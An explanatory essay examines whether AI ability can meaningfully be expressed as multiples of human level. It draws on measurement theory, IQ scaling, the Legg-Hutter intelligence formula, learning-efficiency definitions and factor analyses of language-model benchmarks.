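# Measuring machine intelligence in multiples of human level, and what level advanced capabilities would need

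## What it means to call a system 1,000 times human level

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes state a system's ability as a multiple of a human's. In one informal shorthand, H stands for the ability of one human, so a 1,000H system is a thousand times as able as a person. The shorthand has no agreed definition and no known originator. It appeals because it seems to put very different claims on a single scale. If someone says that a system has reached 1H in programming and that designing molecular machines would take 1,000H, the design work seems to need a thousand times the ability the system already has.

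Older terms for machine intelligence don't quantify it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Many people treat it as a synonym for human-level AI, but Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans are not general intelligences themselves, so the two need not coincide. Superintelligence is beyond both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the idea of greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains. H is an attempt to quantify that "much".

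Nobody can check the claim "this would take a 1,000H system" until its author says who the reference human is (the person or group that counts as 1H), what quantity is a thousand times larger, and which tasks the comparison covers.

### The reference human

Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has used such multiples in public for almost a decade, but his point of comparison has changed several times. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported his prediction of a computer with an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human. In October 2023, he put AGI at ten times the sum of all human intelligence, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he expected a decade later, at 10,000 times "human intelligence", according to a Reuters story carried by CNN (2023). By June 2024, he was applying the 10,000 multiple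 to the most intelligent person on the planet, according to Fortune (2024).

Read literally, the 2023 version puts AGI at about 80 billion H, assuming that intelligence adds up across the world's some eight billion people. If ASI is 10,000 times one human, it is 10,000H, which makes it eight million times weaker than the AGI that came before it. If it is 10,000 times the whole species, it is 80 trillion H. Son presumably intended neither figure, and a news report may have oversimplified what he said, but the wording allows either.

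Son has since explained the figure by analogy. In December 2025 he told South Korea's president that the human brain differs from a goldfish's by a factor of 10,000, and that AI will compare to people in the same way. SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) quotes him on the factor but not on what it measures. The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son* reports that he again defined ASI as 10,000 times smarter than a human at SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2026. But in *CEO Message*, his written account for investors that same month, Son (2026) promises only that ASI will far surpass human intelligence. The multiple looks like emphasis, and it would be a mistake to base any conclusions on it.

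More careful writers also disagree about which humans to use as the reference. Alan Thompson, in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, sets AGI at the level of a median human and ASI at the level of an expert in practically any field. A machine that matched good lawyers at law, good physicians at medicine, and so on through the professions would be superintelligent by Thompson's definition but not by Bostrom's, which requires performance well above the best humans. It would also fall short of what the statistician I. J. Good called an ultraintelligent machine, which must far surpass "any man" according to his 1965 definition, quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's monograph on the intelligence explosion.

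The choice of reference person changes the number, and for some tasks it can make the scale unusable. A median adult makes no progress on a research mathematics problem. If that adult defines 1H, then 1H and 1,000H are both zero for research mathematics, and any working mathematician is infinitely many H. For tasks like this, the reference has to be someone who can do them.

The reference can also be a group. The forum post *Sizes of superintelligence* grades systems as above human, then "Google size", then able to do a century of humanity's work in one year. Bostrom's 1998 paper argues that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though they do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as conversation. If 1,000H meant only "as much as a thousand people can do", a mid-sized company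 would already qualify.

### Horses and humans

One defense of H is that horsepower began in much the same way and became a respectable unit. James Watt needed a way to tell customers what his steam engines could do. He watched horses turn a mill wheel 24 feet across 144 times an hour, or 2.4 times a minute, and judged that a horse pulled with a force of 180 pounds. The wheel's circumference was a little over 75 feet, so the horse walked about 181 feet a minute. Multiplying that by 180 pounds gives roughly 32,600 foot-pounds of work a minute, which Watt rounded up to 33,000.

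Horsepower worked as a unit because work was already measurable. Watt could measure force and distance without referring to a horse, and he used the horse only to set the size of the unit. It did not have to be a typical horse, and real ones could not keep up that effort for long. Engineers now write one horsepower as about 746 watts, and the unit lost nothing when they stopped referring to horses. Without the comparison to humans, H has no underlying quantity, or at least none that people agree on.

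Still, comparing engines to horses raised a problem that also applies to comparing machines to people. taylor.town's *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon*, an essay on why intelligence has no unit, quotes the engineer Thomas Savery, who in 1702 described an engine that would raise as much water as two horses working together. Its owner would otherwise have to keep ten or twelve horses, because horses tire and must take turns. The engine could therefore be rated at two horses by its output at any moment, or at ten or twelve by the number it replaced. Similarly, a system that matches a person minute by minute but runs all 168 hours of the week does the work of about four people who each work 40 hours.

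The essay's other example is the SpaceX Starship, which develops more than 100 million horsepower, though 100 million horses could not put anything into orbit. Horsepower is a sound measure, but we can't infer from a machine's horsepower whether that many horses could replace it. Similarly, even if H were well defined, a 1,000H system might do things that no thousand people could do, or fail at things that any one of them could do.

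Around 2014 the futurist Thomas Frey proposed a Human Intelligence Unit, or HIU, with Watt as his model. Futurist Speaker's *Our Newest Unit of Measure*, his column on the idea, describes an imaginary shopper comparing three robots labelled 4.6, 12.4 and 24.0 HIU. Frey considered basing the unit on the Apollo Moon landing divided by the number of people who worked on it, but could not see what that figure would measure or how it would help compare a laundry robot with a self-driving car. He also considered counting signals between neurons, which he estimated at 86 billion to 17.2 trillion a second in the average brain, depending on its state. A unit based on that count would be unstable, since the count can vary 200-fold within one brain. Frey objected instead that it leaves out ingenuity and imagination. By the end of the column he doubted whether human and artificial intelligence lie on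 the same plane. He never defined what the HIU measures, whose intelligence equals 1 HIU, or what the robots had to do to earn their ratings.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, did this before Frey when he coined the phrase "Machine Intelligence Quotient" in the 1990s for appliances that seemed to reason and learn. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) points out that, despite its name, the phrase had no test or mathematical definition, though others later tried to supply one.

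### What "times as much" requires

Measurement theory has a standard way to say what goes wrong here. It sorts scales by the statements that they can support.

An **ordinal scale** gives only the order of things. The finishing places in a race are ordinal. The runner in second place beat the runner in fourth but was not necessarily twice as fast, and the gap between first and second may be a second or an hour.

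An **interval scale**, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

A **ratio scale** has equal steps and a true zero, as scales of length, weight and duration do. A ten-kilogram sack weighs twice as much as a five-kilogram one, whether the weights are given in kilograms or pounds. "A thousand times as much" needs a ratio scale, because on other scales the multiple can change with the units.

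Measuring ability in multiples of H therefore assumes that ability has a ratio scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI measurement has not even reached an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement. IQ is not a ratio scale either, because its zero is a convention. Whether intelligence could have a ratio scale is a separate question, but several quantities related to it already do: the number of copies of a system, the speed at which it runs, the computation it uses, and the amount it produces. For "1,000H" to be meaningful, a writer has to pick one of these and give some reason to think that ability scales with it.

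In everyday talk, people substitute output for intelligence without noticing. In the forum exchange *Then what does "10x average adult human intelligence" mean?*, one commenter objects that intelligence has no natural units. Another replies that everybody understands a "10x engineer" to mean somebody vastly more productive, with no implication of ten times the intelligence. The reply is fair, but it concedes the objection, because the ten now refers to output. As the objector says, an engineer's output has a monetary value to the company, which can be compared with that of the typical employee's output.

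### Which tasks, and at what price

The objector also worries about the list of tasks. Two systems can be compared on error rate, time taken or cost, but to combine such results into one number, somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how to weight them. These choices matter because how much better or worse AI systems are than people varies a lot from task to task. A commenter under *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, another forum post, describes systems that are roughly as good as experts at one thing and useless at another.

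The same correct measurements can give very different multiples of human level (H), depending on how they are combined. Suppose that a system is 10,000 times as productive as the reference human at one task and a hundredth as productive at a second, and that the two count equally. The ordinary average of the two multiples is about 5,000H. The geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is more usual for ratios, is 10H. If the job needs both tasks, one after the other, the system is slower than the human, or below 1H, because the second task takes it a hundred times as long as it takes the human.

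Katja Grace (2015) argues in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if skills develop at different rates, then by the time a machine has the last of the human skills, it will be far past human level in many of the others, as computers were in arithmetic long ago. A system that is 1H by its weakest skill would therefore seem extremely superhuman to anyone who met it.

Grace separated two further meanings that people confuse: a machine that does what a human does at any cost, and a machine that does it at the price of a human. The first could arrive years before the second, and she thought it should arguably excite economists much less. Price also matters for multiples, so anyone who says that 1,000H is near should specify the price. Suppose a system matches a professional hour for hour, and the professional costs $100 an hour while the system costs $100,000. It is a 1H system, but per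 dollar it is a thousandth of H, and a thousand copies would cost $100 million an hour. If the price fell to $100 with no change in the system's ability, a thousand copies would cost $100,000 an hour, which a large company could pay for something it badly wanted.

### Five readings, one theorem

Bostrom's 2014 book gives the best-known classification of the ways a mind could exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any existing cognitive system in many general domains. This performance requirement excludes ordinary companies, in line with the 1998 paper. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that a human is smarter than a chimpanzee and not just faster.

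"1,000H" can mean any of these, or either of two cruder ideas: that the system uses a thousand times as much computation as a brain, or that it produces a thousand times as much work as a person. The five readings lead to different predictions, even for a single task such as proving a theorem. Let 1H be a competent professional mathematician who could prove a certain theorem in ten years. A fifth of that work is strictly sequential, because each step needs the result of the step before, and the rest can be divided perfectly among helpers. There is also a second theorem that she would never prove in a working life.

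| Reading of 1,000H | The ten-year theorem | The theorem she would never prove |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand copies of her | About two years | No proof, unless numbers make up for what she lacks |
| Her mind at a thousandfold speed | Under four days | A proof only if she lacked nothing but time |
| A thousandfold computation | Depends on how the system uses it | Depends on how the system uses it |
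| A thousandfold output | A hundred such theorems a year on average, though each may still take ten years | No prediction |
| A mind better than any human's | Sooner, by an unknown amount | Possibly a proof, at an unknown pace |

The copies are slow because 999 of them can't help with the sequential fifth of the work, which takes two years at human speed. The other eight years of work shrink to about three days, though the example leaves out the time real teams lose to coordination. The fast mind does the sequential part a thousand times faster too. A mixed system, with a hundred copies each thinking ten times as fast as she does, needs about two and a half months. All three systems do a thousand human-hours of thinking per hour, but their finishing times range from four days to two years.

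It is harder to say what more computation would achieve. The system's owner can use it to run more copies, run the system faster, build a larger model or search for longer. A longer search gains little if the possibilities multiply quickly. With ten options at every step of a proof, for example, a thousand times the computation reaches only three steps deeper. The unit is also imprecise, because estimates of what a brain computes differ widely. In a passage of his 2007 book *Beyond AI* that the Foresight Institute republished, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall listed three values for one human equivalent, ranging from 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. A thousand human equivalents by the lowest value are only a hundredth of one human equivalent by the highest.

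Everything in the right-hand column depends on why she would never prove the second theorem. The essay on taylor.town considers the same question for Fermat's Last Theorem, which stood open from 1637 until Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. It gives four common answers to how many average people, or "joes", it would have taken to do what Wiles did. If an average person only needs more time, perhaps a hundred of them could keep pace with Wiles. If they can't hold enough of the problem in their heads, a hundred might hold it between them. If they lack some necessary mental ability, no reasonable number would be enough. If the two kinds of mind have no common scale, the question has no answer.

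Nobody knows whether the obstacle to finding a proof is a lack of time or a lack of the necessary mental machinery, and this matters more than the size of the multiple. A faster mind will find the proof if the slower one only needed more time, but if both lack the machinery, the faster one will just fail sooner. Running many copies helps somewhat if their attempts differ. A thousand independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Exact duplicates that all follow the same failed approach do no better than a single copy.

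Of the possible readings of "1,000 times human level", a better mind seems most likely to prove the second theorem, but the number has no evident meaning under this reading because it doesn't identify a quantity that is a thousand times larger. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Calling him a 100H or 1,000H mathematician, where an average person is 1H, assumes that the average person lacked only the time or memory to prove it. If the average person lacked some of the necessary mental machinery, or if the two kinds of mind have no common scale, then no multiple of H can express the difference.

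## Whether intelligence has a scale that allows multiples

A number can describe a better mind, and not just more copies or more speed, only if intelligence has a ratio scale. Psychologists have scored human intelligence for more than a century, and computer scientists have written formulas meant to score any possible mind. Some of these scores have a true zero. But most can't support a figure like 1,000H, and the one that comes closest measures something narrower than intelligence.

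### How testers make an IQ score

IQ stands for "intelligence quotient" because early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical fifteen-year-old scored 150. The score was a ratio of ages rather than of ability, and it made little sense for adults, since a typical 60-year-old does not have twice the mental ability of a typical 30-year-old.

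Later tests use rank instead. Lewis explains in his essay on AI measurement that a classical IQ test adds up a person's correct answers, but the tester uses the total only to rank that person against a population. The tester then converts the rank to a position on a bell-shaped normal curve, scaled so that the average is 100 and each standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. Someone who outscores 84% of people is one standard deviation above the average and has an IQ of 115, and someone who outscores about 97.7% has an IQ of 130.

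The highest IQ that this procedure can give depends on how many people there are. The top person among eight billion would be about 6.33 standard deviations above the average, which adds 95 points, for an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average. A normal curve would put one person in about 10<sup>784</sup> that high, so no population could ever be large enough to define such a score. Masayoshi Son's computer with 1,000 times the average human IQ would need a score of 100,000.

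An IQ of 200 does not represent twice the intelligence of an IQ of 100. Testers could just as well have set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, instead of 100 and 15. The same two people would then score 1,167 and 500, and the first would seem 2.3 times as intelligent as the second. With the average at zero, the first would seem infinitely more intelligent. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only because testers fit people's ranks to a normal curve. A different curve would space the same people differently.

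### Extending a scale beyond people

One reply is that a scale can extend far beyond the population used to set it. Suppose that people sprint at 6 metres a second on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A car doing 60 metres a second is 54 standard deviations above the average person, and would score 910 on a "running quotient" built like IQ. That score is sound even though no runner will ever come near it.

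Multiples of human running speed make sense because we can measure speed in metres per second without ranking anybody. Suppose instead that the organisers of a race recorded only the finishing order and used it to calculate a running quotient, the way IQ is calculated. A bicycle, a car and a rocket, each racing separately against the whole of humanity, would all come first and get a quotient of about 195. A classical IQ test is also based only on rank. Extending it would require a unit of mental ability that, like metres per second, doesn't depend on ranking.

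Even with that equivalent, the quotient would not give the multiple. The car is ten times as fast as the average person, but its quotient is 9.1 times the average. If people's speeds varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the car's quotient would be 1,720, even though neither its speed nor the average person's had changed. To get "ten times as fast", we have to compare the speeds in metres per second.

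Lewis makes the same point with athletes. A sprinter twice as good as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about five seconds, but nobody can say what a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would do.

Some mental abilities can be measured in units with a true zero. Reaction time, vocabulary and digit span (how many digits a person can repeat after hearing them once) are examples, and all correlate weakly with general intelligence. But they don't make good units for it. Most people manage about seven digits, while memory athletes train themselves to manage hundreds without becoming superintelligent. Learning 1,000 more words makes a much bigger difference to a speaker who knows 2,000 than to one who knows 30,000. And an AI company can double a model's response speed by giving it more hardware, without changing the quality of its answers.

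Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, grade tasks by the share of the world's population that would succeed at them. If p is that share, the task's level is −log<sub>B</sub>(p). With a base B of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they start from results on school and cognitive tests and have a language model estimate how everyone else would do. They treat the levels as a ratio scale. Level 0 means that everybody succeeds, and changing the base changes all levels in the same proportion, so the ratios between levels stay the same.

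On this scale, let 1H be the level of a task that half of all people can do. A task that a quarter can do is then at 2H, one that an eighth can do is at 3H, and in general one person in 2<sup>n</sup> can do a task at nH. One in eight billion is about one in 2<sup>33</sup>, so the hardest task that anyone alive can do is at about 33H. Only one person in about 10<sup>301</sup> could do a task at 1,000H.

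IQ also gives a different multiple from Romero and colleagues' scale, though both start from how rare a person is. The rarest person in the world scores 33 times the median on their scale but 1.95 times the median on the IQ scale, because the two scales use different mathematical functions to turn rarity into a number. Their scale is still useful for measuring how far up the human range a system reaches in each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. Romero and colleagues find that current AI stands higher in knowledge than in the other dimensions. Above the top of the human range, though, the formula gives no level, because the share of people who succeed is zero.

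### A formula for any possible mind

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that makes no reference to people. It scores an agent π, which can be anything that observes and acts, as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here μ is an environment, meaning a world with its own rules and a reward for doing well in it. It might be a simple guessing game or a simulated economy. E is the set of all environments a computer could in principle simulate. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

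K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference computer. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> turns complexity into a weight that halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit environment about a millionth. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments, so the score is in effect an average of the agent's performance, with simple environments counting most.

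In theory, this score is what H needs. It has a true zero, for an agent that earns no reward in any environment, and it covers both humans and machines. But it cannot exceed 1. The reference computer uses programs chosen so that none is the beginning of another, and by a standard theorem the weights of such programs add up to at most 1. No reward exceeds 1 either. If a human scores h, no agent can score more than 1/h times as much.

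So if the human score h were 0.5, no possible mind could exceed 2H, and if it were 0.1, the limit would be 10H. A 1,000H system could exist only if h were 0.001 or less. Nobody knows h, because no computer can calculate the score exactly. But simple environments account for much of the score's weighting, and people cope reasonably well with simple patterns, so h may not be tiny.

An agent could master an enormous number of difficult problems with no visible change in its score, because an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10<sup>−301</sup>. The cap on the score therefore doesn't show that superintelligence can't amount to much. Any bounded score has such a cap. A student who gets half the marks in an exam can't be beaten by more than a factor of two. If we counted lost marks instead, a rival who scored 99.9% would be 500 times better.

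The multiple also depends on where zero is set. Suppose a human scores 0.5, a machine scores 0.8, and an agent that does nothing scores 0.4, because some environments reward idleness. The machine is at 1.6H if we compare the raw scores, but at 4H if we count only what each scores above the idle agent.

A more serious problem is the reference computer. Programs that are short on one computer may be long on another, so the choice of computer determines how much each environment counts. With just two environments, for example, a human might earn 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second, while a machine earns 0.8 and 0.3. If the first environment takes 2 bits on the reference computer and the second takes 6, the weights are 1/4 and 1/64, and the machine scores 3.2 times as much as the human. On a computer where the two lengths are swapped, the machine scores only 0.38 times as much, even though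 its behaviour is the same.

Theorists' standard answer is that any such computer can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length, so complexities on the two machines differ by no more than a constant. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, notes that theorists often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit for this reason, but acknowledges that it may matter in practice. It can certainly matter for multiples, because even a 100-bit interpreter allows the relative weight of two environments to shift by a factor of more than 10<sup>30</sup>. The report also mentions choosing the reference computer to favour environments relevant to our world. That is sensible, but it brings back the problem of deciding which tasks count and how much, which the formula seemed to avoid.

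### From AGI to the theoretical limit

Genewein and colleagues use the measure to describe what may lie beyond human-level AI. They mark three points on a continuum of scores: AGI at the level of the median human, ASI above large groups of human experts at almost everything people do, and AIXI at the far end. AIXI is a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. No computer can run it, though programs can approximate it, and the simplest approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve their scores steadily. A thousandfold increase in computation may therefore raise the score very little.

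They give no scores for AGI or ASI and say they don't use the measure literally. Their argument needs only the order of the three points and a large gap between the first two. They describe the size of that gap in terms of human labour. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. At the low end, 10,000 experts working for ten years put in 100,000 expert-years, and the ASI does better in one year. Someone counting labour could call that 100,000H, with an expert as the reference human. But the same system's Legg-Hutter score can't exceed 1/h times a human's, and 1/h might be less than ten.

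The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues added this condition because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, people could match any ASI by building one and asking it for the answer. So 1H has to be defined by a date as well as a reference person. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improved its performance. They rejected this partly because it sets a higher standard, perhaps a much higher one, if people can use AI to extend their own abilities.

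The value of h is also ambiguous because it depends on how much the person has already learned. AIXI is a learning method that starts out ignorant. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that it should be compared with a model's design and training procedure, scored over its whole lifetime, and that comparing AIXI with a trained model requires first giving AIXI the same training data. Similarly, a newborn who has to learn every environment from nothing would have a different h, and hence a different cap, from a physicist with 20 years of education.

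### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence differently, as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the complaint behind this definition, which is that benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can give a system skill through enough training data without the system gaining any general ability to reason.

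This definition is the most promising for expressing intelligence in multiples, because experience can be measured in units such as hours. If one learner reaches a given standard at a new game after 10 hours and another needs 10,000, the first is a thousand times as efficient, regardless of how scores are distributed in a population.

However, the multiple applies only to that game and that standard. Suppose one player reaches beginner level in an hour and another in ten hours, but they need 5,000 and 10,000 hours to reach master level. The faster player learns ten times as efficiently when measured at beginner level, but twice as efficiently at master level. The players must also start with the same knowledge, which is hard to arrange when one is a person and the other a machine. A person brings eyes, hands and years of everyday life to a new game, while a language model may have read the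 game's rules and thousands of discussions of its strategy.

Efficiency also has a limit, because a learner can't extract information that the examples don't contain. If the best human needs three examples to learn a new pattern, and the pattern can't be identified from fewer than two, no system can be more than 1.5 times as efficient as that human.

By this definition, some very able systems may fall below 1H. Genewein and colleagues mention collections of training text that reach three trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A person who read 250 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 80 years would read about seven billion words, so such a collection holds more than 300 lifetimes of reading. A model trained on it might answer questions in more fields than any living person could, yet have learned each field less efficiently than a student does. Someone who wants to use the model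 for chemistry will care more about its answers than about how efficiently it learned. Chollet's definition gives the multiple a clear meaning in particular cases, but people usually mean something else when they call a system superhuman.

### One dimension or many

All of these measures put minds on a single line. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2017 that no such line exists because intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no single meaning. A contributor to the discussion *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* similarly argues that a species with a completely different evolutionary history would excel at things that baffle us and fail at things we find effortless.

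If intelligence has many dimensions, a multiple usually depends on their weights, but multiples are still possible. A system at least a thousand times as good as a person in every dimension would be at 1,000H or more under any weighting. But each dimension would need its own ratio scale, so the problem of finding one recurs for each dimension.

The essay *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts that intelligence has many facets and defines AGI as the point where we can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than humans. This definition works as a threshold, but it can't be used to measure how far past that threshold a system has gone.

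Human test results give some support to the idea of placing intelligence on a single line. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. According to Krakauer, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. Versions of g from test sets designed by separate groups of researchers correlate at more than 0.95. g also predicts educational attainment and job performance.

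g may reflect a real capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Alternatively, test scores may correlate because different tests draw on overlapping samples of many separate abilities, or because abilities help one another to develop. In these last two cases, g would summarise a person's abilities without causing them, as a share index summarises share prices.

Even if g, the general factor of intelligence, is real, it would not provide a ratio scale. It is derived from correlations between test scores, which do not change if a tester adds 50 points to every score or doubles them all. It therefore contains no information about where zero ability lies.

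Several researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Ilić and Gignac found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)*. Krakauer writes that their sample had 591 models and that they interpreted the results as evidence of achievement, or acquired knowledge, more than intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

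Krakauer's own figure is 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. The simpler explanation for such a high figure is that models improved over time, rather than that they have a stronger general factor than humans. Early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, which, as Krakauer points out, inflates the correlations. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with skill at arithmetic because both increase with age. When he divided the models by period, the leading factor accounted for 92% of the variation between March 2023 and March 2024, on a set of four benchmarks, but only 64% from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The second figure is based on four models, so the decline may not be real.

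Other studies have found two or three factors. The ADeLe Team, a group that rates tasks by the abilities they demand, blames these disagreements on factor analysis, which detects only abilities that differ between the models in a sample. If every model can write grammatical English, or none can, the analysis does not detect grammar as an ability. Psychologists can tolerate this limitation because human abilities have a stable structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months. The benchmarks in these studies also cover a small and uneven part of what minds can do.

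Krakauer also converts the general factor into a score from 0 to 100, but the ratios between these scores depend on which models are in the sample. GPT-3.5-Turbo gets 14 and GPT-4 gets 58, about four times as much. Zero is the score of the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, which could hold a conversation. If someone added an older model that stood 50 points lower and rescaled everything, GPT-3.5-Turbo would get about 43 and GPT-4 would get 72, only about 1.7 times as much.

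A further difficulty for H is that the common factor among humans may differ from the common factor among AI models. Lewis expects that IQ tests would sort AI models much less well than they sort people, and that AI benchmarks would sort people less well than they sort models. A single scale works within each group because its members resemble one another. To illustrate comparison across groups, Lewis imagines a bat scientist reporting that humans have astonishing vision and atrocious sonar. Expressing a model's intelligence as a multiple of H requires a scale that fits both groups.

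Instead of a single scale, the ADeLe Team uses one for each of 18 abilities chosen in advance, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences. Each scale rates how much a task demands of that ability. The team then profiled 15 language models and used the profiles to predict which new questions each model would answer correctly. On kinds of task not used to build the profiles, the predictions scored from 0.73 to 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A set of 18 levels is harder to quote than a multiple of human level, but we can test it against a system's later performance.

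### The missing vertical axis

Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the most thorough case against measuring AI progress in amounts. A graph of AI capability over time needs a label on its vertical axis, and Lewis argues that no available label lets us compare distances along it. Another essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, criticizes the practice of plotting benchmark scores and then doing mathematics on the curve to find speed-ups, which may come from the units.

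Inferring ability from a test score depends on two links. The first connects the score to whatever the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions. The second connects that skill to what we care about, such as being good at mathematics. Even if both links are fairly loose, a higher score is still evidence of greater ability. But working out how much greater requires both links to be almost exact. Somebody who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets four, but not 50% better.

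In sprinting, the link between what we measure and the ability is almost exact, because being fast means running fast. In football the link is loose. Lewis observes that Zidane did not run ten times as fast or kick ten times as hard as an ordinary professional. The best players are slightly better than the rest on the parts of the game we can measure, but they may be ahead by orders of magnitude in championships and earnings. So Zidane is 1.1 times or 100 times as good as a typical professional, depending on whether one compares measurable skills or results.

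The value of an extra percentage point also depends on the job. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might transform a field.

Lewis applies the argument to the measures that people plot. GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, went from 2.7 to 150 when the index's makers changed the scale. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, is harder to dismiss because it has real units and a true zero. At a 50% success rate, it was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this one version update added more capability than the whole history of computing up to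 Opus 4.5.

Lewis thinks that conclusion is absurd and suggests how it arises. The time people need for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential gains in task length. This conjecture fits psychologists' findings on how long people take to answer test questions. If it is right, a system could have a horizon a thousand times as long as the average person's and still be less capable than the best humans.

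Lewis's readers raised several objections. One, in response to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* on the forum LessWrong, was that different measures of AI agree with one another. The Epoch index and time horizons correlate at 0.85, which suggests that they track something real. Lewis accepts this but says it supports only the claim that one model is more capable than another.

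Lewis himself considers a deeper objection, that there may be no "true" capability for the measures to distort, in which case no axis would be better than another. He replies that we can recognise a bad measure without having a perfect one. Nobody would accept the value of birthday presents as a measure of a happy childhood. We can even compare some gaps by judgement. The United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and most people would agree that the gap with North Korea is much larger. But such judgements are too rough to give multiples.

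The history of temperature offers some hope. Early thermometers had the same defects as benchmarks. Mercury froze and alcohol boiled at temperatures that people wanted to measure, and in between, the two liquids gave different readings because they expand at different rates. Thermodynamics eventually supplied a scale with an absolute zero. Lewis allows that a theory might do this for intelligence, but he points out that the thermometer readings differed only slightly, while measures of AI produce curves of entirely different shapes. These measures also have few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water. The argument therefore shows that nobody has a ratio scale of general capability now, not that one is impossible. It also doesn't apply to multiples of things that already have units, such as hours of work or dollars of revenue.

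### A composite index

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to build an overall scale anyway, modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki scores AI systems on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination with others, physical embodiment, accuracy of world model and economic throughput. Each axis runs from 0, a strong existing baseline such as a well-tuned language model, to 1, a target such as the performance of an expert team. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together after raising each to the power of its weight.

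The index has some merits. Chojecki defines most of the axes by formulas that other people could apply, and the geometric mean penalises lopsided systems. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine axes and 0.01 on the tenth gets about 0.63, where an ordinary average would give it 0.90.

Chojecki's index fails as a source of multiples at both ends of its range. Every axis is cut off at 1, so if the target is an expert team, a system that just matches the team and one that far surpasses it get the same score. This is a ceiling effect, in which a test can't measure ability above its top score. A zero on any one axis also makes the whole index zero. A person whose economic throughput fell below the language-model baseline would have an index of zero, however good their other nine scores were, and no system's level could be expressed as a multiple of that person's.

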